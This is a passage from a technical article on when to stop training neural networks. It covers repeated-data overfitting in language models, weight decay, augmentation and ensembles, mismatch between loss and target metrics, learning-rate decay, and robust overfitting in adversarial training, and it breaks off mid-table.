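Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Their loss is the average cross-entropy of these predictions. Developers have traditionally trained them on so much text that most passages appeared only once, which left little opportunity to memorise. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, expect this to change because training computation grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. Training several times on the same text is then the obvious way to use the extra computation.

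Without strong regularisation, repeating the training data soon does harm. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million weights on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the usual amount for a model of that size. Over 100 epochs, the validation loss fell to a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and rose from then on.

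Larger models reach their minimum validation loss sooner. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained 18 models with 11 million to 680 million weights on 100 million tokens, without weight decay. The epoch with the lowest validation loss fell from 21 for the smallest model to 6 for the largest. The larger models generally still had a lower minimum loss, so overfitting earlier does not make a model worse.

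For a model with 85 million weights, increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million tokens reduced the best epoch from 14 to 9. Ten times the text therefore allowed only about six times as many updates, compared with ten times as many for diffusion models.

In Chen and colleagues' run, the loss showed no sign of a second descent in the 84 epochs after its minimum, and Yang and colleagues describe their curves as U-shaped. With repeated text, the loss therefore probably won't come back down if training simply continues, so the case for longer training depends on regularisation.

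### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight can stay large only if the training examples keep pushing it up. A pattern that recurs throughout the text does this more consistently than a single memorised passage. Kim and colleagues used AdamW, a common version of gradient descent in which each update shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. At a learning rate of 0.003, the usual decay setting of 0.1 shrinks the weights by 0.03% per update, and a setting of 1.6 shrinks them by about 0.5%.

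Kim and colleagues searched for the best combination of weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs on 200 million tokens of web text. For a model with 300 million weights, the best weight decay was 1.6, which is 16 times the customary value.

| Weights in the model | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
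| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

They compared these models with ones that kept the customary weight decay but had their own best learning rate and number of epochs. The comparison is fair to early stopping because the models with customary weight decay also trained for about the right time. None of those models got below a loss of 3.75, and the one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million. With tuned weight decay, the model with 300 million weights reached 3.57, and every larger model improved on the one before.

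Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found an even larger gain with half as much text. On 100 million unique tokens, a model with 257 million weights had a loss of 3.88 with a weight decay of 0.1 and a tuned number of epochs. Tuning the weight decay and learning rate as well reduced the loss to 3.42. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 2.1% to 3.3%.

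Both groups changed the learning rate and the number of epochs together with the weight decay, so their results do not isolate what weight decay contributes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, did isolate it. They trained hundreds of models, with up to a billion weights and up to 16 epochs, at weight decays of 0.1 and 1.0 and with all other settings the same. Then they fitted a formula for the final validation loss. With N for the number of weights, U for the number of unique tokens and R for the number of passes after the first, its simplest version is

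L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

The first three terms are a standard formula for models trained on fresh text. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, the second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. In the third term, a repeated token counts as much as a new one. The last term is the loss added by repetition, which grows with every extra pass, and faster for large models and small datasets. The constant P is the overfitting coefficient, and raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced it by about 70%.

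Strong weight decay also raised the loss at every computing budget in models that saw each token only once. It helps only when tokens are repeated enough for the smaller overfitting term to outweigh this increase. For 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues calculated that the two effects balance at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

To check, they used the formula to pick the best model size and number of epochs for each weight decay, then trained those models. At three times the break-even budget, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 20.3 with strong weight decay and 23.1 with the usual amount. The model with strong weight decay had 1 billion weights and trained for 6 epochs, while the other had 3 billion and trained for 2.

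Strong weight decay does not help with every kind of repeated training. Kim and colleagues further trained an already trained language model with 3 billion weights on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Repeating the text improved the model's average score on mathematical tests, but extra weight decay did not help. The large gains from strong weight decay have so far come from models trained from scratch on far too little text for their size.

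### Data augmentation

Another way to prevent memorisation is to change the examples every time the network sees them. Practitioners commonly flip or crop photographs, and Chen and colleagues tried three equivalents for text. They replaced some input tokens with random ones while still training the model to predict the original text. They also fed it half of the passages backwards, and sometimes trained it to predict a token up to five places ahead instead of the next one. They measured validation loss on unaltered text, read forwards.

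| Change to the training text | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Half of passages reversed | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predicting further ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| All three, with 5% random tokens | 3.805 | 68 |
| All three, with 15% random tokens | 3.879 | 292 |

Every change in the table lowered the minimum loss and delayed it, but a later minimum was not always lower. The combination with 15% random tokens kept improving until epoch 292, yet its best loss was still worse than that of random tokens alone, which came at epoch 28. Chen and colleagues think the random tokens spoil the context the model needs for predicting further ahead. The number of epochs before overfitting begins is therefore a poor measure of how well a regulariser works.

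These gains may also overlap with those from weight decay. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, a third of the usual value and about a fiftieth of the value Kim and colleagues found best for a model twice the size. Xu and colleagues tested a related method on models that already had strong weight decay, adding a second loss for predicting the next token from partly masked text. The method lowered every model's loss, but only by about 0.006 for the smallest and 0.03 for the largest, compared with a reduction of 0.21 from Chen and colleagues' best combination.

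Xu and colleagues also re-examined a reported advantage of diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked tokens and so train on many altered versions of each text. With a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model had 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. Most of the original gap had therefore come from weak regularisation, although this does not prove the ordinary model better, because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's true loss. A new remedy for overfitting should have to beat a model with well-tuned weight decay to count as an improvement.

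### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same data, whose outputs the user averages. Averaging cancels some of the errors that come from overfitting, because separately trained models do not all make the same ones. Yang and colleagues put this in a formula for a simplified kind of network. With K members, the expected squared error is

C + V/K

The error of an ensemble of K networks is C + V/K, where C is the error the members have in common and V measures how much their predictions differ. In the analysis, C stays bounded however long training lasts, while V keeps growing. Dividing V by K reduces the late rise in error, so the best time to stop is usually later than for a single network. As the ensemble grows, the best stopping time increases without limit in some versions of the model and settles at a fixed value in others.

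Their language models also did better with later stopping. Across six model sizes and ensembles of up to four members, the best epoch grew roughly as K^0.27, where K is the number of members, so an ensemble of four needed about 45% more epochs than a single model. Ensembles of four had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 lower than single models with the same total number of weights and training budget. These models had no weight decay, so part of that gain might disappear with better regularisation.

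Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of their regularised models and estimated that even an infinitely large one, trained on 200 million tokens, would only reach a loss of 3.43. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each reached a lower loss.

In nearly every case, an ensemble did best when its members were trained for twice as many epochs and with half as much weight decay as the best single model. Each member therefore overfitted more than would be best for a model used alone. For models with 300 million weights, this change reduced the estimated loss of a very large ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27. Stopping each member at its own validation minimum would therefore be too early.

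Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of them. Kim and colleagues avoided this by having the ensemble generate new text and training a single model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model had 300 million weights, reached a loss of 3.36, and kept 83% of the ensemble's gain over the best regularised model of that size.

### What regularisation leaves to decide

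Regularised runs still have a best stopping time. For the model with 300 million weights, tuned weight decay raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 16, and training beyond that gave a higher loss. All of Chen and colleagues' augmented models also eventually overfitted.

The formula of Lovelace and colleagues shows why this should be so. For a fixed model and dataset, the benefit of another pass keeps shrinking while the overfitting term grows by the same amount each time. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives the best total number of passes:

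1 + R = (β · B · U^(1−β) / (P · N))^(1/(1+β))

The best number of passes is finite for any P above zero. If β is around 0.3 and the other constants stay the same, a 70% cut in P multiplies it by about 2.5. This is only a rough guide, because the other constants also change with weight decay. N is in the denominator, so larger models should stop sooner, as Yang and colleagues found.

Regularisation is therefore better seen as an addition to choosing a stopping time than as a replacement for it, and the combination takes far more compute to tune. With early stopping, one run covers every training length. Kim and colleagues needed a separate run for each length because their learning-rate schedule fell to zero at the planned end of each run, so the first eight epochs of a 16-epoch run were not equivalent to a complete 8-epoch run.

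Kim and colleagues started their search from a guess, tried the next higher and next lower value of each setting, moved to any combination that did better, and repeated this until no neighbour did better. With three settings, confirming the final choice takes seven complete runs. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, whose best run had 8 epochs, those seven runs total 60 epochs, not counting the earlier rounds of the search. They repeated the search for every combination of four model sizes and four amounts of text.

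Saving time by abandoning runs that look bad is also risky. With strong weight decay, the loss fell much more slowly at first than with the usual amount, and became lower only near the end of training. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend comparing such runs only after they finish. Dropping whichever run is behind at the halfway point would tend to discard the better one.

Copying settings from a smaller model did not work either. When Kim and colleagues took the weight decay that was best for a model with 150 million weights and applied it to larger models, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. But when text and model grew in proportion, the best settings hardly changed from a weight decay of about 0.8 and about 16 epochs. This suggests tuning a small model on a proportionally smaller sample of the text and using those two settings for the large model, which would take less compute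 than tuning the large model directly. For someone who can do only one run, stopping at the validation minimum is still the protection against overfitting that takes the least compute, though a tuned weight decay would probably give a better model.

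## The case against judging a model by its training loss

Practitioners who stop at the validation minimum and those who train past it both seek the lowest loss on new data. A third group thinks this may be the wrong goal. A loss is suitable for training because gradient descent can follow its slope, but lowering it does not necessarily make the network better at its job. Apicella and colleagues call this loss-metric mismatch. It is worst for the training loss, which a network can also lower by memorising, but it affects validation losses too.

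### How a total can fall while the important part gets worse

Many training objectives are weighted sums of several terms. Those of protein-design models often are, and even plain cross-entropy is the sum of calibration error, which rescaling the outputs can remove, and refinement error, which it cannot. Suppose the objective is

L = A + wB

where B measures what the practitioner cares about, A is some other term, and w is a fixed number, the loss weight. Between two epochs, A falls from 1.00 to 0.70 and B rises from 0.80 to 1.10.

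| Loss weight w | Total before | Total after | Result under a patience rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.25 | New best checkpoint, counter back to zero |
| 2 | 2.60 | 2.90 | No improvement, counter goes up by one |

Both rows describe the same two checkpoints, and in both B has become worse by 0.30. With a loss weight of 0.5, the rule saves the worse network as the new best. With a loss weight of 2, it moves closer to ending training. The result changes at w = 1, where the fall in A exactly cancels the weighted rise in B. For a given pair of curves, then, the loss weight alone decides when the rule fires. (Training with a different w would also change the curves themselves.)

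Gradient descent does not prevent B from rising, even on the training data. Write ∇A and ∇B for the lists of slopes of A and B with respect to every weight in the network. A short step with learning rate ε changes B by about

−ε(∇A·∇B + w|∇B|²)

When the training loss is the sum of two terms, A and B, each gradient descent step has one part that lowers A and another that lowers B. The part that lowers A can also raise B, if it moves the network's weights in directions that increase B. When this happens and A is steep enough, the increase in B outweighs the decrease from the other part, so B rises even though the total loss falls.

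### Scales, timing and penalties

The total loss is also a poor guide when one of its terms is much larger than the rest. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a tutorial, describes a network with 22 parameters trained to solve a differential equation. Its loss is the sum of the error in the equation and the error in the starting value. After 15,000 epochs the equation error was about 979 times the starting-value error, and from about epoch 3,000 the curves for the total and the equation error were indistinguishable. This did no harm, because the starting value was already almost exactly right and the solution was off by only 0.043%. But with equal loss weights, doubling the starting-value error would have raised the total by only 0.1%.

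The terms of a loss can also begin to overfit at different times. If term A is lowest on validation data at epoch 5 and term B at epoch 20, and both curves are parabolas of the same width, then the total A + wB is lowest at epoch (5 + 20w)/(1 + w). That is epoch 10 when w is 0.5 and epoch 15 when w is 2, neither of which is the best epoch for A or B.

In *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy*, Butterworth and Spindler (2026) trained a network called Zoobot to answer ten questions about the shapes of galaxies, such as whether a galaxy has spiral arms and how many, using 230,000 images that volunteers had already classified. After each epoch they added up the validation losses for the ten questions, and they stopped training after eight epochs without an improvement in the sum. They acknowledge that the network could still be improving on several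 questions at that point while getting worse or standing still on others, but they accept this because one network has to answer all ten.

The trade-off is inferred from the design of the rule, not from a measured loss of accuracy, but the ten questions are unlikely to reach their best at the same epoch. Some are harder than others, and some have far fewer answers to learn from. The question about the bulge in edge-on galaxies received only a third as many votes as the question of whether the galaxy was smooth. Doubling the number of training images clearly improved the network's counting of spiral arms, but did little to improve its detection of them. Butterworth and Spindler judged the finished networks by their accuracy on each question, which avoids adding up unlike quantities.

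Some terms in the training loss, such as a penalty on large weights, do not measure errors. If the penalty coefficient is 0.0001 and the sum of squared weights grows from 1,000 to 3,000, the loss rises by 0.2 even if every prediction stays the same. Leaving penalties out of the validation measure solves this problem.

### Game-playing networks

AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero learn board games by playing against themselves. For each position, the network outputs a predicted result v and a probability p for every move. A search program uses these to explore possible continuations, and arrives at better move probabilities π. The game eventually ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, gives the training objective as

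l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The training loss has three terms. The value loss is the squared error in the predicted result, and the policy loss is the cross-entropy between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. The third term is a penalty on the network's weights θ. The loss does not include playing strength, which researchers measure by making programs play one another and computing Elo ratings. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of about 64%.

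The targets also change during training, because π and z come from the network's own games. The loss can fall because those games have become more predictable, even if the network plays no better.

*Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) compares loss with playing strength in small-board Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, a five-in-a-row game. The experimenters left out the weight penalty and trained networks on the value loss alone, the policy loss alone, their sum or their product, with eight runs of each. In 5×5 Connect Four, Elo ratings fell during training even though the losses also fell.

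Ratings from games played during training can be badly biased, so this result is weak evidence by itself. The experimenters also held a tournament between all 32 final networks and a random player. On the same board, the highest-rated networks were trained on the value loss alone and reduced it to about 0.15. Networks trained on the sum of the policy and value losses reduced the value loss to about zero but played worse. Each network's loss was measured on its own games, which may partly explain why a lower loss didn't mean stronger play. Training on the value loss alone also produced the strongest players on the 6×6 boards for Othello and Connect Four, but in Gobang, training on the policy loss worked better.

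Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero networks of many sizes to play Connect Four. They measured every network's loss on the same positions, which came from random games and were labeled by a program that plays perfectly. Playing strength rose steadily with size until it approached perfect play, and a network with twice as many weights as its opponent had an expected score of about 65%. Value loss changed little with size and rose again among the larger networks. Policy loss fell with size but stayed far from its minimum, and the smallest networks had a higher policy loss than a player that gives every legal move the same probability. Neumann and Gros concluded that neither loss was a good indicator of strength.

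The random positions may be part of the reason, since good players seldom reach them. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) describes an AlphaZero program that played optimally although many of its predicted results were wrong, and that generalised poorly to positions it had rarely or never visited. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that larger networks did have a clearly lower value loss against the perfect program's labels on positions from AlphaZero's own games. A loss can therefore be a reasonable guide to strength if it is measured on positions that come up in play.

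A network's average loss can improve while its loss on some positions gets worse, as happened with networks trained on Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Above a certain size, these networks played worse. Most of the seeds are gone by the end of a game, so the same few endgame positions recur in many games and count heavily in the average loss. The larger networks predicted the results of these positions better and those of early positions worse. In the largest network, the average value loss improved during training, while the loss on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose.

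Early positions matter more for playing strength, because a search can solve most endgames with little help from the network. But the average loss over positions is a weighted sum like A + wB, in which each kind of position is weighted by its frequency. Leaving late positions out of training did not fix the problem, so the difference between early and late positions probably explains only part of it.

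### Networks that solve physics equations

A physics-informed neural network takes a position x and a time t and outputs an estimate u(x, t) of a physical quantity, such as temperature. It is trained without example solutions, using a loss that adds up how badly u violates a known equation, the boundary conditions and the initial state at a finite set of points. The practitioner, however, wants a small solution error, the difference between u and the true solution.

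A standard test is the convection equation

∂u/∂t + 50 · ∂u/∂x = 0

with u = sin x at the start. The true solution is a wave, sin(x − 50t). But u = 0 also satisfies the equation perfectly at every point, and only the starting state is wrong. A network can therefore get a low loss by matching the sine wave at the start and going flat soon afterwards, since it then violates the equation only during the short time in which it flattens.

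*FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on this equation. The solution error in the table is the average error as a percentage of the average size of the true solution.

| Method | Training loss | Solution error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, 64-bit arithmetic | 0.000005 | 0.6% |
| PINNMamba | 0.0001 | 1.8% |
| PINNsFormer | 0.0009 | 3.3% |
| Plain network, 32-bit arithmetic | 0.0133 | 69% |
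| QRes | 0.0153 | 75% |
| RoPINN | 0.0189 | 63% |
| KAN | 0.0250 | 62% |
| PirateNet | 0.0347 | 97% |

When the losses differ by a factor of ten or more, the method with the lower loss also has the lower error. Among the five methods at the bottom, the loss is a poor guide to the error. KAN had nearly twice the loss of the plain 32-bit network but a slightly lower error, although the difference in error is close to the variation between runs. It is also hard to tell from the loss alone how large the error is, since a loss of 0.0133 goes with an error of 69%.

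Xu and colleagues blamed a stopping rule in their optimiser, L-BFGS, which ends a round of updates when the changes become smaller than 10⁻⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot register a change of less than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to the number 1, so the rule stopped the updates too soon. When they switched a stalled network to 64-bit arithmetic and continued training, the solution error fell steeply but the loss fell only slightly, so anyone watching the loss would have thought that training had finished.

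Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, disagreed about the cause. They computed the loss at 10,000 random points not used in training, and it stayed high while the training loss fell. The network had satisfied the equation at the training points but not between them. When they penalized sharp changes in the equation's violations around each point, even a 32-bit network solved the convection equation. On this account, the fault lies in the training loss, and a validation loss of the same form would have exposed the failure.

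Andersen and Matsubara warn that their training loss includes the penalty, so it is not directly comparable with that of Xu and colleagues' 64-bit network. On the Allen–Cahn equation, Andersen and Matsubara's network had a loss of 0.000040, three times that of the other network. Its solution error was 0.0096%, compared with 1.6%, so choosing the network with the lower loss would have meant accepting over 150 times the error.

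He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, compared 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic on the convection equation, using the same five random starts for each. With 32-bit arithmetic, all five plain networks had errors of at least 80%. With 64-bit arithmetic, one got below 5%, three ended between 5% and 8%, and one stayed at 74%. Stopping too soon therefore seems to explain much of the failure, but not all. They did not test the penalty, so their results don't show how much overfitting contributes.

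For some equations, a low loss does guarantee a small error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews a proof of this for an elliptic equation, the type that describes steady states such as the final temperature of a heated plate. The solution error is bounded above and below by how far the loss exceeds its minimum. But the proof uses the loss over the whole region, while training checks only a sample of points. In the numerical tests of *Improving the accuracy of physics-informed neural networks via last-layer retraining* (2026), the violation of the equation and the solution error also followed very similar curves.

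*EvoPINN* (2026) lists several reasons why a low loss may go with a large error when no guarantee links the two: too few points, imbalance between the loss terms, a network unsuited to the solution, and unfinished optimisation. In *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026), a network satisfied its equation almost exactly but still produced a clearly wrong temperature distribution.

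### Why training loss misranks network designs

Researchers also use losses to choose between network designs. Comparing training losses is fair only if every design computes its loss the same way, which is often not the case.

Dropout can give the better of two networks the higher training loss. It switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. Suppose a network with dropout gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 when all its parts are on, but during training it gives 0.9 half the time and 0.6 the other half. Its average training loss is 0.31. A second network, trained without dropout, always gives 0.85, for a loss of 0.16. Once dropout is off, the first network's loss is 0.11, which is lower than the second's.

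Augmentation has a similar effect because it makes the training examples harder. Butterworth and Spindler trained Zoobot with six sets of image changes. The version trained with only cropping had the easiest training task, yet it was almost always the least accurate on new galaxies. On one question about spiral arms, it was more than ten percentage points behind when trained on a tenth of the images, but only a few points behind when trained on all of them.

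Training losses computed with different loss weights can't be meaningfully compared. The second checkpoint in the example above has a loss of 1.25 or 2.90 depending on w. Practitioners can make training losses comparable across designs by recomputing them with dropout and augmentation off, without penalties, and with the same loss weights.

Judging a model by its training loss does not correct for differences in capacity, because a larger network can lower its loss by memorising more. Training longer on the same examples can lower the loss in the same way. In *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, 15 epochs per round of self-play gave a lower training loss on 6×6 Othello than 5 or 10. But in a later tournament, at the highest amount of search tested, networks trained for 10 epochs per round had higher ratings than those trained for 15. These were single runs, so the difference may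 be partly luck.

### When training loss is a good guide

If training passes through the data only once, the network's loss on each batch comes from weights that have not yet learned from that batch, so it estimates the loss on held-out data. An average over recent batches lags a little because it includes losses from earlier weights, and duplicated examples or dropout also make the training loss differ from the held-out loss. With those exceptions, someone who trains a language model on each passage once can read the training loss much like a validation loss. This removes the objection about memorising but not the one about mismatch, since a held-out loss may still differ from the target metric.

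A related idea has worked well in automated searches for network architectures. The probability that a model gives to a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities it gives to each example after learning from the earlier ones, so

−log P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₖ −log P(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the model's loss on an example it has not yet seen. A model that learns general patterns quickly does well on later examples and has a low sum. This sum is an established criterion for choosing between Bayesian models, which keep a probability for every setting of the weights.

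Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*, carried the idea over to ordinary networks by adding up the training loss over T epochs of B batches each:

TSE = Σₜ (1/B) Σᵢ ℓₜ,ᵢ

Here ℓₜ,ᵢ is the loss on batch i of epoch t. After the first epoch, the model has already seen the examples, so the Bayesian result motivates the method but does not prove that it works. Ru and colleagues tested the method on thousands of image classifiers whose final accuracy they knew. With at most half of the full training time, versions of the sum that favour recent epochs ranked the classifiers better than early validation accuracy did.

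In another test, candidate networks inherited their weights from a larger shared network and trained for 100 more batches. On CIFAR-10, ranking the networks by summed training loss gave a correlation of 0.70 with their true ranking, compared with 0.44 for validation accuracy. On a larger and harder set of architectures, the correlations fell to 0.30 and 0.11.

The sum succeeds partly because it is less noisy. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), rankings by a single reading of validation accuracy changed a great deal from one epoch to the next, while rankings by summed training loss were consistent. When Ru and colleagues limited the sum to the last few epochs, a window of one epoch worked best. A sum over one epoch is equivalent to the ordinary training loss averaged over one pass through the data.

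The method avoids most of the problems described above because every candidate trains with the same settings. It works less well once candidates begin to overfit. If any candidate does, Ru and colleagues advise using the sum from slightly before the epoch when overfitting begins, or switching to validation accuracy, which they still consider the best measure for fully trained networks. Their results therefore support using training loss to discard weak designs quickly, but not to choose the final network.

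### Monitoring each term separately

A practitioner who has to train on a weighted sum can still plot each term separately, on validation data and without its loss weight. In the first example, a plot of B would show the rise from 0.80 to 1.10 whatever the value of w. If B is the term the practitioner cares about, the stopping rule can monitor B instead of the total.

The plots become harder to act on as the number of loss terms grows. Zoobot's ten questions give ten curves, which probably reach their minima at different epochs, so the practitioner must choose one checkpoint or keep several. False alarms also become more common. If each of ten independent curves has a 10% chance of rising at a given epoch through noise alone, at least one will rise about 65% of the time.

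A problem within a single loss term can also go unnoticed when each term is plotted separately. In Oware, the value loss improved on average but got worse on openings, which Neumann and Gros found only by separating early positions from late ones. Practitioners need to know which cases matter before they can split a loss this way.

Often no term in the loss measures what the practitioner wants from the model, and measuring it directly can take a lot of work. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* compared 81 trained Othello players and one random player by having every pair play ten games, over 33,000 in total. For a new physics equation, there may be no known solution to compare with. The practitioner then has to rely on the loss at points left out of training, or on how well the same method solves similar equations with known solutions.

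## How learning-rate decay and local minima affect the stopping point

Even the right measure on the right data can mislead if read at the wrong point in the learning-rate schedule. Learning-rate decay, which reduces the size of the weight updates as training goes on, can have two opposite effects. In some runs the validation loss is flat for dozens of epochs and then drops sharply as soon as the rate falls, so stopping on the plateau would have been too early. In other runs the held-out error reaches its minimum just after a cut in the rate and then climbs until the end of training, so the cut seems to trigger overfitting. Practitioners who have seen the first kind of run treat a plateau as a reason to lower the rate, while those who have seen the second are quicker to stop.

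### Why the loss levels off at a high learning rate

A small batch of examples gives only an estimate of the slope, and the error in that estimate keeps the weights moving after they have reached the bottom of the loss. Take a single weight w, and let the loss above its minimum be ½hw², where h is the curvature. The true slope is hw. A batch gives hw + ξ, where ξ is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². One update with learning rate η is then

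w → (1 − ηh)w − ηξ

Squaring both sides and averaging removes the cross term, because the error is independent of w:

E[w²] → (1 − ηh)² · E[w²] + η²σ²

The first term shrinks the old distance from the minimum and the second adds new scatter. If ηh is between 0 and 2, the two balance when E[w²] = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). Multiplying by h/2 gives the average excess loss at which training levels off, known as the noise floor:

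ησ²/(2(2 − ηh))

With h = 1 and σ² = 4, the floor is about 0.105 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.010 at 0.01. The scatter is in the weights, so it raises both the training and validation loss. A plateau at a high learning rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network has finished learning.

*Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) gives the same formula with σ² divided by the batch size, so doubling the batch size halves the floor. It also shows that the distance to the floor is multiplied by (1 − ηh)² at each step, which is why it makes sense to start with a high rate. Suppose the excess loss starts at 50 and the target is 0.02. Reaching the target takes about 420 steps at a rate of 0.01, but only about 160 if the first 40 use a rate of 0.1. If the rate stays at 0.1, the average excess loss never gets that low.

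The model leaves out nearly everything about a real network. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), which still uses it, calls it "deliberately minimal". But it is enough to show how a patience rule can fail. On a plateau, the validation loss varies randomly around a nearly constant value. If this variation is independent from epoch to epoch, the chance that any of the next T epochs beats the best of the previous n is T/(n + T). After 45 epochs on a plateau, the chance of a new best in the next 5 is only 10%, so a rule with a patience of 5 will probably end the run. If the schedule doesn't cut the learning rate until epoch 100, such a rule will almost certainly stop training first.

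### Progress hidden by oscillation

Many language model developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of training, and then falls to a small value or zero, typically over the last 10% to 20% of the steps. The loss stays high during the constant phase and drops steeply during the decay. The final loss is often at least as low as with the older cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run.

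Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain the effect of decay by comparing the loss landscape to a river at the bottom of a steep valley. A high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the valley sides, but it also moves them downstream quickly. They proved, for a straight river and under some conditions on the shape of the valley, that the expected loss is close to the sum of two parts. The first is the height of the river at the point reached, which depends on the sum of all the learning rates so far. The second comes from the bouncing and is proportional to the current learning rate. Decay removes most of the second part, so the progress made downstream becomes visible in the loss.

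An example with two weights shows how misleading the loss can be in the meantime. The first weight is the one from the noise-floor calculation, and it now measures distance from the river. The second measures progress downstream, where the loss falls by 0.001η per step. Training starts on the river at a loss of 1.

| Step | Rate 0.1 throughout | Rate 0.01 throughout | Cut from 0.1 to 0.01 at step 500 | Cut from 0.1 to 0.01 at step 1,000 |
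|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.055 | 1.005 | 1.055 | 1.055 |
| 700 | 1.035 | 1.003 | 0.960 | 1.035 |
| 1,000 | 1.005 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.005 |
| 1,200 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.910 |

At step 500, the run with the higher learning rate has gone ten times as far downstream, but its loss is 0.05 higher than the other run's. After 200 more steps, now at the lower rate, its loss is 0.960, compared with 1.003 for the other run. Choosing the run with the lower loss at step 500 would therefore have meant keeping the worse one.

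To look for such a valley in a real network, Wen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, at a constant learning rate for 25 billion tokens. They also copied the model at 20 billion tokens and trained the copy for another 5 billion while decaying the rate. For each run, they measured the loss along a straight line between the weights at 20 and at 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle of the line for the constant run, as it would between opposite sides of a valley, but fell smoothly from one end to the other for the decayed run.

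They suggest that the steep sides come from words that are hard to predict and the gentle river from facts that are nearly certain. In one test, they trained GPT-2 further on invented sentences about the residents of different cities. Decay reduced the loss most for cities where residents had many different names. For cities where nearly everyone had the same name, the loss was slightly higher than without decay. In this small test, decay therefore improved the average loss but slightly worsened the part that reflects factual knowledge.

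Later experiments support the valley picture. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues branched many decays from one checkpoint of a language model with 210 million weights (*Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, 2025). Their plots of the loss show a valley at the start of the decay, and the valley fades as the weights settle into a basin. Over a few updates, the weights moved almost at right angles to the direction in which the decay eventually took them. According to the review of earlier work in *AMUSE* (2026), updates restricted to the few steepest directions fail to reduce the training loss, while updates in the other, flatter directions still reduce it.

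In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) found the same loss curve and valley shape in a language model with 160 million weights and an image classifier with 334,000. The classifier needed a longer decay, 35% of training rather than 20%, to do as well as with a cosine schedule.

A rival explanation does not involve a valley. Schaipp and colleagues noticed that a formula from the theory of convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate dips, predicts a loss curve of almost the same shape. Belloni and colleagues found that both of their networks behaved almost as that theory requires, so their results do not show which explanation is right. This hardly matters for choosing a stopping point, because under either explanation slow progress at a constant learning rate can precede a large improvement.

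### Robust overfitting

The strongest evidence that decay can also do harm comes from adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to resist small alterations designed to fool it. For each training image xᵢ with label yᵢ, an attack program searches for the small alteration δ that raises the loss ℓ the most. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image. The training objective is therefore a minimum over a maximum:

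min_θ Σᵢ max_δ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

On CIFAR-10 the attack can usually change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust error is the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained adversarially robust classifiers for 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, they started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% just after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though robust error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried.

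| Dataset | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Ordinary error at best robust checkpoint | Ordinary error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
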